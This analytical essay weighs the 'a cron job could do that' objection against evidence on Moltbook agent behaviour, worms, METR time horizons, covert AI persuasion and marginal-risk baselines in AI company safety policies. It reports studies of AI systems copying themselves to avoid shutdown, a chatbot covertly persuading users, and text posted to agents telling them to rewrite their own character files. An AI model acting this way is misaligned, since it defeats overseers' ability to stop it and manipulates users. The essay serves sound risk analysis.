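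It is less clear what the difference confirms. Li's explanation is that owners who prompted their agents by hand were the first to notice that the site was back. But according to another passage, the agents on a timer resumed first because they didn't need reconnecting, and this is also taken as confirmation. A check that succeeds whichever group returns first provides little evidence. If every agent needed its owner to log it in again, the order of return mainly shows which owners were paying attention.

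The measure can misclassify an agent that doesn't post at every heartbeat. If an agent wakes exactly every four hours and posts at a random half of those heartbeats, its CoV will be about 0.71 in the long run, which Li counts as mixed, even though no human has intervened. To get below 0.5, it would have to post at more than three quarters of its heartbeats.

The shutdown could also make a regular agent look irregular. For example, an agent might post every four hours except for one 44-hour gap while the site is down. With nine ordinary gaps and the long one, the average is 8 hours, the standard deviation is 12, and the CoV is 1.5. Li would then classify the agent as human-influenced, even though it posts on a timer. Li removed gaps shorter than a second but doesn't mention removing the shutdown gap. That gap would affect only accounts that posted both before and after the shutdown, and about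 two thirds of all accounts first posted later. Still, when Li looked at a few days at a time, the autonomous share was 47.9% just after the restart and 39.3% in the days after that, far above the 15.3% for the whole fortnight.

Regular timing can also be mistaken for a lack of human influence. If an owner writes "promote my cryptocurrency" into an agent's instructions and leaves it running for a week, its timing will be regular, but every post will carry out the owner's wishes. Li found no association between an account's timing and how promotional or artificial its posts looked. Li takes this to mean that timing and content measure different kinds of human influence, though it could also mean that timing is a poor measure of influence.

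Li finished the study within three weeks of Moltbook's launch, relied heavily on AI tools, and warns that errors may remain. People were probably behind much of what happened on Moltbook, as the Wiz investigation also suggests, but the 15.3% figure is much less certain.

### Where the famous posts came from

Li also traced six themes that had made headlines, using keyword searches to find the earliest post on each and then checking its author's timing. The first posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from accounts with irregular timing. The first anti-human post came from an account in the mixed range, but such posts became about one-seventh as common after the shutdown, which Li took as a sign that they had depended on people. Agents wrote about "my human" because Moltbook's own instructions suggested it. The origin of the secret language was unclear.

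No theme came from a clearly autonomous account, but Li could classify the timing of only four of the six first authors. In the population, 15.3% of accounts look autonomous. If these accounts were just as likely as the others to start a craze, there would still be about a 51% chance (0.847⁴) that none of the four first authors was one of them.

The decline after the shutdown is also weak evidence. Posts about "my human" became nearly four times rarer, though Li doesn't attribute those posts to people. Agents can also start talking about consciousness without a person prompting them. Platformer notes that copies of Anthropic's model Claude, which ran many of the agents, tend to drift towards that subject when they talk to each other. Scott Alexander connected his own agent to Moltbook, and it wrote much the same kind of post as the others.

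### Four accounts and 131,399 comments

The clearest coordination Li found was of a very old kind, bulk posting by a few accounts. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, nearly all of them on February 5. These made up 32.4% of the comments Li collected through that day. Li collected only some of the later comments, but agents posted 3.86 million over the fortnight, and the four accounts' share of that total was about 3.4%.

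Comments from at least two of the four accounts appeared on 877 posts. The typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and three quarters of the gaps were under a minute. Li concluded that one operator was probably running all four from a script that went through the posts in order. But the text of the comments varied more than an ordinary account's, probably because the operator used a language model with several different prompts.

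Any programmer could have written a script to visit the posts and switch between accounts. Only the 131,399 varied comments needed more than a script. Li similarly describes the agents here as tools no different in kind from the automated scripts on human networks. The accounts shared a goal and varied their wording, but there is no sign that they responded to one another, and their activity had almost stopped within a day. On the October 2026 scale, they would rank as coordinated synthetic personas at most.

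### Did the agents respond to each other?

In Li's data, when one agent commented on another's post, the second agent commented in return about 1% of the time, compared with 20 to 30% on human networks.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a larger study covering a longer period, found the same pattern in 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments collected up to March 9. In that data, 91.4% of authors never returned to a discussion they had started, and in 85.6% of conversations no reply received a reply. Nearly two thirds of comments neither supported nor disputed the post they were attached to. The study put the share of returned interactions at 3.3%, compared with 22 to 60% on human platforms.

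The file of instructions did lead the agents to change their behavior together. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies to identify six changes to Moltbook's instructions and compared them with the agents' activity. A new limit on posting took effect at once. General advice, such as to upvote good posts, had no effect until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist that agents followed at each visit. By then the instructions told agents to visit every 30 minutes instead of every four hours. After Moltbook redesigned the checklist in March, the number of posts per day halved. Owners losing interest could explain some of that fall, but Zerhoudi and colleagues also link the earlier jumps in activity to changed instructions.

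Routine edits by Moltbook's operators changed what tens of thousands of agents did, which bears on Willison's warning that whoever controlled the instructions could control the agents. The agents didn't have to talk to each other, because they were all reading the same file. Someone making the cron-job objection could fairly reply that criminals have long controlled hijacked computers this way, by having them fetch orders from a central server. But the Storm computers could only carry out orders that somebody had programmed, while an agent can try to follow any instruction in plain English, using its owner's files and passwords.

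Other studies of Moltbook differ on how much coordination there was. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports many of the same statistical regularities as in human communities, but such patterns describe a group as a whole and may appear even if few of its members answer each other. *MoltGraph* (2026) reports that a comment often set off rapid activity by other agents, even when none of them replied to it directly. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026, a separate group from Ning Li) found that no agent kept its influence for long and that the agents reached no stable consensus. It attributes this to the lack of a shared memory and concludes that large numbers and frequent contact are not enough to produce a society.

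In the most direct measure, cited in *Governance by Design* (2026), Yee and Sharma found that agents on Moltbook succeeded at 6.7% of cooperative tasks. This shows some coordination, but the rate is well below the 25% at which *Governance by Design* suggests coordination would start to matter.

*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), a September study of that year's incidents with autonomous agents, offers a possible explanation. Moltbook gave its agents no particular shared task. In one of the other cases, agents had a hard task, an imposed constraint and a stake in the outcome, and together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. The study also describes agents forming groups and opening private channels, much as people do in an emergency. The cases differed in many ways besides the task, so the study can't prove that the task made the difference.

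If that explanation is right, Moltbook is poor evidence about what a deliberate campaign could do. The 150,000 agents that impressed Karpathy had no common purpose, and anyone running a campaign would give their agents one.

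## Persistence: running on a schedule and staying in operation

After Moltbook shut down, the heartbeat could keep waking an agent for months, but the agent couldn't post anything unless its owner had reconnected it.

"Persistence" can mean repeating an action on a schedule, which cron does as well as any program, or staying in operation despite faults, changes and attempts at removal. People who worry about a system that nobody can get rid of have the second meaning in mind. "A cron job can run for years" is true in the first sense, but people often use it to answer worries about the second.

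### What staying in operation takes

Any program that runs for years without its author will meet some of the problems in this table.

| Problem | Can a fixed script deal with it? |
|---|---|
| The computer crashes or restarts | Yes, because cron or a similar program can start it again |
| A password or key expires | Yes if renewal is automatic, but not if the service introduces a new form or a phone check |
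| A bill falls due | Yes, while there is money in the account |
| Other software changes | Only if the author foresaw the change |
| Someone deletes the program | Yes, if there are copies on other computers |
| Someone invents a new defence | No, unless the author writes a new version |

A script can therefore do much of this. It fails when something happens that its author didn't plan for, which becomes more likely the longer the script runs.

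In a hypothetical example, a script depends on five things, such as a password and the layout of a web page, and each has a 2% chance of breaking in any month. If any of them breaks, the script stops for good. An agent depends on the same five things but can repair nine breakages in ten, so each has only a 0.2% chance per month of stopping it for good.

| | Still running after one year | Still running after five years |
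|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | 30% | 0.2% |
| Agent that makes repairs | 89% | 55% |

After a year, the agent is three times as likely as the cron job to be running, and after five years it is more than two hundred times as likely. An afternoon-long demonstration would show almost no difference between the two.

Companies run the same cron jobs for decades because their staff fix whatever breaks. Someone who says a cron job could do this for years is usually thinking of a cron job plus a person who maintains it. The agent would replace that person. This makes little difference to a company that already has engineers, but it could matter to a criminal who wants to run a hundred such operations and only has time to maintain three.

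### Two worms

The best evidence for the cron-job objection comes from worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the first famous one on November 2, 1988. By the usual estimate, it reached about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time, though that figure began as a guess.

Before copying itself to another computer, Morris's worm checked whether that computer already had a copy. Morris realised that administrators could protect their machines by faking a yes, so he made the worm ignore a yes one time in seven. According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991, he underestimated how often the worm would check the same machine. Copies piled up until computers slowed down or crashed, which alerted people to the worm. Programmers worked out how to stop it within about a day. The court put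 the cost of dealing with the worm at between $200 and more than $53,000 per site.

Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, lasted much longer. It spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, infecting computers whose owners had not installed the update. Estimates of its size in early 2009 ranged from a few million computers to 15 million. In 2015, researchers at Delft University of Technology still counted nearly a million infected machines, although Conficker's operators had abandoned it years before.

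Conficker, a worm with no intelligence, kept running after its owners lost interest in it. It had so many copies that it didn't need to repair itself. In the invented example, a fixed script has a 0.2% chance of lasting five years, but out of 10,000 copies about 23 would survive. A worm can also replace lost copies by infecting new machines. The estimate of 23 assumes that the copies fail independently, though. If all 10,000 relied on the same web page, a redesign of that page could stop them all.

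The table's last row covers what Conficker could not do without people. Every day, each infected computer generated a list of internet addresses where new orders might be waiting. A group of companies and researchers worked out the same list and took over the addresses first. Conficker's authors then released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, and the defenders had to organise registries around the world to block those too. People on both sides changed their plans, while the worm only followed its rules. In 2015 a million copies were still checking for new orders, but none came.

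Simple software, such as the Conficker worm, was hard to remove long before language models existed. Anyone who fears that AI will make software hard to remove therefore has to explain what AI would add. One possible answer is that an AI worm could revise its own plans after its creators had lost interest.

### Cron as an attacker's tool

Cron is also a less reassuring comparison than it sounds, because attackers use it too. MITRE, an American non-profit, publishes a catalogue of attack techniques in which cron has its own entry. The entry lists persistence as one of its purposes, which the catalogue defines as keeping access to a computer through restarts, changed passwords and other interruptions. For example, an intruder can add a line to cron's table that restarts their program after somebody stops it.

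Here a timer helps a program stay in operation, so the two senses of persistence overlap. This supports the objection in one way, because intruders have had this method for decades and don't need an AI agent to use it. But a simple cron job can still do harm if it belongs to an intruder. Defenders at least know where to look, since the cron table is a text file and a suspicious line stays there until somebody deletes it.

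Unwanted instructions can also persist in an agent's own files. Modern Descartes' *Agents with agency* (2026) reports that somebody posted text on Moltbook telling agents to rewrite the file that describes their own character. The essay calls this text a fairly harmless virus and says the Morris worm was fairly harmless too. Once an agent has copied such text into its notes, deleting the original post doesn't remove the copy, and a scanner that looks for malicious programs may miss it because it is written in ordinary English.

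The same essay suggests that agents are superhuman partly because of their "sheer stamina". Cron can keep running for at least as long, since it stops only when the computer does. Stamina is more worrying in a program that can also change its approach. The essay argues more convincingly that attackers and defenders have stayed roughly level because both are short of human attention, and that agents could upset this balance.

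### Copying a model

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that AI systems built on two freely available models, Meta's Llama31-70B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen25-72B-Instruct, could copy themselves (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). They also reported that the systems could use this ability to avoid shutdown and to create a chain of copies. In the worst case, they wrote, this could lead to an uncontrolled population of AIs.

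The obvious reply, that copying files is trivial, is correct about the copying itself. A downloadable model is a set of files, and a short script could copy them every night and start the copy. Morris's worm copied itself in 1988 onto computers whose owners had not agreed to it. But the models in the Fudan study also solved the problems along the way without a script that spelled out the steps. That is evidence about their ability to plan, but much weaker evidence that they would be hard to get rid of.

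A large model is also harder to hide than a worm. The Llama model has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. At the usual two bytes each, they take up 140 gigabytes, and even a version compressed to 35 gigabytes needs far more memory than most home computers can spare. Conficker could run unnoticed on an office PC, but a copy of the model needs expensive hardware. Whoever pays for that hardware has a reason to check what it is doing.

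Many agents send their requests to a company that runs the model, so copying the agent means copying some text files and an account key. A script can do this easily, but the company can stop every copy that uses the key by cancelling it.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), a follow-up to the first Fudan paper, notes that earlier evaluations tested subtasks separately and found models lacking in creativity, planning, problem-solving and "persistency", which presumably means that the models gave up too soon. The follow-up tested the whole task from beginning to end and again concluded that AI systems could replicate themselves.

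Testing the whole task is useful because a model that passes every part may still fail to combine them. But the result depends on what the test counts as the whole task. If the test provides a suitable computer, the system doesn't have to find one, pay for it, or keep it after the owner objects, and these are the harder problems for a program that nobody wants. The early failures are also poor evidence about the models of late 2026, which can finish much longer tasks.

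### Tasks that take a person 27 hours

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures this by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's newer tasks, which have checkable answers. In March 2025 the best figure was about an hour.

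METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that agents typically finish several times faster than people. A 27-hour time horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can run alone for 27 hours. Repetition doesn't make a task longer, so solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By the same rule, a cron job that has emptied a log every night for fifty years has done a task of a few seconds about 18,000 times.

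METR's example of a long task is fixing a complicated system where each repair reveals a new problem, so whoever does it has to remember what they have already tried. Keeping a neglected program running can require the same kind of work, so a long time horizon is some evidence that an agent could handle the changes that stop a script.

It is weaker evidence that the agent would survive for long, because success half the time is a low standard. If an agent met one 27-hour problem a month and stopped for good the first time it failed, its chance of lasting a year would be 1 in 4,096.

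A timer could let the agent try again, but that would help with only some tasks. METR found that on tasks near the limit of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, an agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with the mixed third, so about a third of the tasks would remain undone however many times the agent tried. If each attempt instead had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would be enough about 97% of the time.

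A good measure of how long an agent could look after itself would be its time horizon for 99% success. In a January note published by METR (2026), a lead researcher on the original study explains that measuring this would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths. He adds that METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require working with others. In an earlier comparison, time horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. An agent may need to use a computer this way to renew a subscription on an unfamiliar website.

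The figures are also imprecise. In March, METR (2026) reported that its older collection had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that the choice of tasks often leaves an error of a factor of two in either direction. METR has since added longer tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. For a time horizon of 27 hours, that gives a range of about 12 to 62 hours.

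Models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful, though newer models came close to an acceptable standard. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and that none met its standard for an employee. A program that has to keep itself running would face some problems with clear answers, such as whether a login works, and others without, such as whether an administrator has become suspicious.

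Lasting for years doesn't require a long time horizon, however. Conficker couldn't have done any of METR's tasks.

### Eight weeks of hints

A system can also stay in operation for a long time without achieving much. Schroeder and colleagues expect lasting presence to make AI swarms more influential. They predict that agents active around the clock could embed themselves in communities and gradually shift the discussion, eventually changing their language, symbols and identity.

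Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a related idea with a chatbot they built. People used it for four weeks, and then 3,160 of them were randomly divided into three groups for another eight. In one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant, but one of those groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

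| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval, in points | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The assistant was always available but rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, even though participants were paid to have at least ten a week. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen the subject mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the site to create more opportunities, but 40% still never saw basic income mentioned.

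Rarity doesn't fully explain why the covert arguments had less effect than the open conversation. Among people who received the covert arguments, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as those with few, but were no more persuaded. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

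The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while someone in the covert group might have seen the last hint weeks earlier. In a separate test, they had the assistant praise social media to people who were paid to discuss it. About 60% of the effect in that test remained after three weeks. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would still be about 0.22 standard deviations, six times the covert effect.

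Fading also matters for the swarm prediction. Suppose each hint moves a person's opinion by 1 point and half of the accumulated effect wears off before the next hint. The total then approaches 2 points, whether the hints continue for a year or for ten. If only 5% wears off between hints, the total approaches 20 points. Constant presence can change opinions a great deal, but only if little of the effect wears off between hints.

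Weekly surveys in the experiment showed no clear build-up of the effect. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations gave an opening for the subject in the last day before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had an opening in the last seven days. The effect seems to fade, but Velez and colleagues caution that the difference may have other causes, because these groups depend on what people chose to talk about. There was also little to accumulate, since the subject came up only two or three times per person on average.

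People in the covert group also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that tried this for years might lose the users it was trying to influence.

A swarm would have some advantages over this chatbot. It could choose forums where people already discuss the subject and start the discussion itself. Its members could also argue openly and at length, because a swarm has to hide only who is behind the accounts, while the chatbot had to hide that it was arguing at all. Schroeder and colleagues also expect people to be swayed by what seems to be widespread agreement, which one assistant in a private conversation can't imitate. Eight weeks is also short compared with the periods they have in mind.

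A swarm would still need people to read and respond to what it wrote. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong effects found in studies have not appeared outside them, although every political campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology. This absence can't rule out a successful secret campaign, which might leave no evidence, but it makes it harder to assume that accounts that post around the clock will change many minds when people can scroll past them.

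## Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Someone who says "a cron job could do that" raises a sensible question about how much a new system adds to what people can already do, but usually assumes the answer is nothing. Marginal-risk analysis requires evidence for the answer, whether it is nothing, a little or a great deal.

"Marginal" here means additional, as it does in economics, rather than small, as it often does in ordinary English. A marginal cost can be large. For someone who already owns a house, the marginal cost of a second one is its full price.

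### Six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure for this kind of analysis. The paper covers open models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own computer. Once such a model is released, its developer can't monitor its use or withdraw it.

One of their examples is the automated search for flaws in software:

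1. *Name the threat.* Hackers might use an open model to find flaws they can exploit. They could be individuals, small groups or governments, with very different resources.
2. *Describe the risk without open models.* Hackers have long had fuzzers, programs that feed odd input to another program until something breaks. An attacker needs to find only one flaw, while the defender has to worry about all of them.
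3. *Describe the existing defences.* Companies can run the same tools on their own software first, pay outsiders who report flaws, and build in layers so that a single flaw doesn't expose everything.
4. *Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.* Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had successfully used one in this way. They also doubted that closed models were much safer, because a company can't easily distinguish a criminal searching for flaws from a programmer checking her own code.
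5. *Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.* The same models can make fuzzers more thorough and help explain what a malicious program does.
6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* The analysis assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools, that they would spend money on using them, and that improved models wouldn't tip the balance towards attackers.

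Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. An engineer who said "hackers already have fuzzers" would have reached the same conclusion in seconds, using only the second step. But he wouldn't have known what could prove him wrong, because he would have skipped the last three steps, which list what to check. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found flaws in Chrome extensions a year later. That was the kind of evidence that had been missing in early 2024, though it came from a closed model.

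Kapoor and colleagues reached a very different conclusion when they applied the same six steps to sexual images of real people, altered without their consent. They called the marginal risk considerable, even though people had been making such images with Photoshop for years. Users could adapt an open image model to depict a specific person, and after that almost anyone could use it, with no skill at editing pictures. There were already real victims, and Kapoor and colleagues saw no easy defence.

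### What earlier studies left out

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of the dangers of open models, each about a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Four of the studies, on spear phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, had no evidence for the fourth step. The studies may still be right about the danger, but they couldn't establish by themselves that open models had increased it.

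This may be why the two sides of the debate often talked past each other. One researcher would show that a model gave accurate information about dangerous viruses, and another would reply that the information was already on the internet. Both could be right, but neither had measured how much further a person would get with the model than without it.

More than two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with a baseline. It also says that a comparison at release isn't enough, because users can later retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, which might greatly increase the risk it adds.

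Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the six steps cover only known kinds of misuse and don't weigh the risk of releasing a model against the benefits.

Some dangers of a new system have no counterpart in older tools. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the risk without language models as its baseline, but notes that this doesn't work in the same way for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. A cron job, for example, doesn't try to deceive the people testing it. If the baseline risk is zero, the marginal risk equals the total risk, so comparing the system with an older tool doesn't make the added risk any smaller.

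### Compared with what?

The size of the marginal risk depends on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists several baselines that AI companies could use. A company can compare its new model with a human doing the same task, the technology of an earlier year, its own previous model, or a competitor's model.

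In an invented example, a company asks 100 beginners to attempt a dangerous task using its new model, and 31 succeed. It then repeats the test with other groups, who use something other than the model.

| Baseline | Successes without the new model | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 26 |
| The best AI of 2023 | 8 | 23 |
| The company's previous model | 28 | 3 |
| A competitor's current model | 30 | 1 |

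The company could truthfully report that its model enabled 26 more people to do something dangerous, or that it enabled one.

If the competitor's model will stay available to everybody, a single additional success is a fair estimate of what the release will change. The 26 is an estimate of how much difference AI as a whole has made. A government deciding whether to worry needs the 26, and would be badly misled by the single additional success.

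*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating an increase in risk in absolute terms rather than as a percentage, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. Sharks kill so few people that a 5% increase would usually mean less than one additional death a year worldwide.

### Twelve small increases

The main worry about recent baselines is that they change as new models are released. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) describe two kinds of baseline. A *pre-AI baseline* is a world without modern AI, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A *post-AI baseline* includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers' safety policies used the two inconsistently. They warn that with a post-AI baseline, every model can look safe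 by itself while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

Suppose a certain kind of attack kills 100 people a year before AI exists. Companies then release twelve models, and each raises the risk 8% above the level the previous one left.

| Release | Deaths per year afterwards | Added by this release | Increase since the previous release | Increase since before AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 108 | 8 | 8% | 8% |
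| 2nd | 117 | 9 | 8% | 17% |
| 6th | 159 | 12 | 8% | 59% |
| 12th | 252 | 19 | 8% | 152% |

After twelve releases that each raise the risk by 8%, the risk is about 2.5 times its starting level (1.08¹² ≈ 2.52). If the companies had a rule against releasing any model that raised the risk by more than 10%, all twelve would pass when compared with the previous release, but every model from the second onward would fail when compared with the world before AI.

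The percentage also hides some of the growth. The twelfth release adds more than twice as many deaths as the first, although both add 8%.

A company can also get a large increase past such a rule by splitting it across several models. One model that raised the number of deaths from 100 to 126 would break the 10% rule, but three successive models that each raised it by 8% would reach about the same total without breaking it. This can happen unintentionally, because when a company releases models more often, each one differs less from the last.

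Small differences are also hard to detect. If a test can't reliably measure changes smaller than 10%, the company may honestly report twelve times in a row that it found no increase.

The risk doesn't have to grow like this. A model that only repeats what an existing one can do may add no risk, and better defences could bring the number of deaths down again. The 8% is invented, and the example shows only that the total increase can be large even when all twelve comparisons are reassuring. Because of this danger, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that developers can't make the release of an open model depend on a comparison with their previous open release. But it also says that comparing a new model with other available models, instead of with the web, can help measure what one release adds.

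A pre-AI baseline has problems of its own. It gets harder to measure every year, because researchers have to find people who will do without AI for the comparison group, and search engines now put AI answers at the top of the page. A company also can't tell from this baseline what to do next. In the example, refusing the twelfth release would prevent 19 deaths a year, but the other 133 annual deaths that AI had added would continue, and if the earlier models were open, nobody could withdraw them.

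So it would be a mistake to use only one baseline. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which kind of baseline they are using, disclose more about what makes their models risky, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Developers hadn't agreed on a baseline by the following spring, when *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) again described their choices as inconsistent and warned that shifting baselines could hide a rise in total risk.

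### What company policies allow

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published policies for handling severe risks from their models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the policies referred to competitors' models, openly or by implication. The table describes the versions in force then.

| Company | How competitors' models could affect its decisions |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones |
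| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if it confirmed that a competitor had released a dangerous system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | It might relax security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | A model reached the critical level only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | It considered how much a model added to available tools, including open models |
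| Amazon | It considered how much a model added to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Meta's rule comes closest to the cron-job objection. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models on the same day, and either would be enough for a terrorist. The attack would happen without the first model, because the second is available, and it would happen without the second because of the first. Neither model meets the definition, although there would be no attack if both companies had held back. (Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applied the rule in practice.)

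*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lowered Google DeepMind's score because the company's policy allowed it to justify releasing a model by measuring the added risk relative to competitors' models.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI explained their reasoning. Anthropic argued that if a competitor had already created the danger, relaxing its own safeguards would add little risk. OpenAI argued that such a competitor would limit how much good OpenAI's safeguards could do. It also said it would relax them only if it rigorously confirmed the facts, concluded that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announced the change publicly, and remained more protective than the competitor.

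The last condition is weaker than it sounds. If we could score safeguards out of 100, and the competitor's scored 20, OpenAI could weaken its own from 90 to 21 and still satisfy the condition. A third company with the same policy could then weaken its safeguards to 22.

### When a competitor's model makes no difference

The companies' reasoning can be correct. If a terrorist needs one capable model without safeguards, and one is already available, removing the safeguards from a second, similar model may not help him. But Williams and colleagues point out that he has to know about the first model and be able to switch to it easily. In practice he might just use the most famous chatbot, and then it matters a great deal whether that chatbot refuses to help him.

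The argument also assumes that a second model adds nothing to the first. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely, because models have different strengths and someone can use one for the steps that the other does badly.

The reasoning fails completely for harms that depend on the number of users. Suppose two companies have 50 million users each. Without safeguards, each company's chatbot gives fatal medical advice to one user in a million per year, and with safeguards, to one in ten million. If only the competitor has dropped its safeguards, its chatbot kills 50 people a year and the careful company's kills five. If the careful company follows, the total rises from 55 to 100. The additional 45 people weren't using the competitor's chatbot, so they would have lived if the careful company had kept its safeguards.

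Loss of control may work similarly. If a model has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control with terrible results, the chance that at least one of two such models does so is nearly 2%, if they fail independently. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might make each other more dangerous, for instance by exchanging code.

Even where the reasoning is correct, a company may not know enough to use it. It has to judge the capability of a competitor's model and the quality of its safeguards, some of which competitors keep secret. Companies have trouble judging even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards without having determined whether the model needed them. A company also has a commercial reason to conclude that its competitor is careless, since that conclusion saves money.

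Courts don't always accept the excuse either. Williams and colleagues describe a man who works in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two is enough to give him cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the man would have got cancer anyway from working in the other four. Some courts would still hold every owner liable.

### Anthropic's policy in 2026

In the first version of its policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic dropped that approach when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, argues that the overall danger depends on several companies, and that if one stopped to improve safety while the others continued, the developers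 with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic therefore separates its own plans, which don't depend on what its competitors do, from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't promise to follow alone.

In 2025, the comparison with competitors was an exception to Anthropic's promise. It has now become the reason for not making the promise.

The current policy also requires Anthropic to explain its decision publicly if it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk. It must publish what it knows about competitors, how this affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company,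 must both approve. Anthropic also says it will acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

Under its policy, Anthropic uses a fixed baseline to determine whether a model is dangerous, but may use a moving one to decide whether to go ahead. For example, a model crosses the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons if it lets a well-funded team do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote explains that "otherwise" can mean a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so that baseline doesn't move when a competitor releases a new model.

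This division seems reasonable, as long as readers get both answers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised Anthropic's August 2026 report for covering both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk given that other developers' models exist.

Competitors' behaviour can also raise Anthropic's standards. If the company has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case that they have contained the catastrophic risks, it commits to matching or exceeding them, and to delaying its own models until it can. This commitment has the same weakness as the argument for lowering safeguards, because both depend on Anthropic knowing what its competitors are doing, and Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it often won't know.

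### For and against the concept

The best practical argument for using marginal risk is that people can sometimes measure it when they can't measure total risk. Catastrophes are rare, so nobody has good data on how likely a particular model is to cause one, but researchers can give one group a model and another group a search engine and compare their results. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case about organisations that replace an existing process with an AI system. These organisations often don't know which decisions were correct, or won't know for years, so they can't calculate either system's error rate, but they can still examine how the two systems differ.

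Considering marginal risk also helps people avoid wasting effort. If a company spends $10 million to stop its chatbot from answering a question that any search engine answers, it makes nobody safer, and it could have spent the money on something that would. Users with innocent reasons for asking also lose a useful answer.

Other industries make similar comparisons but choose a stricter baseline. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. This makes the baseline the best existing practice rather than that of the least careful competitor. An airline couldn't persuade a regulator to let it cut back on maintenance by pointing to a competitor with more passenger deaths.

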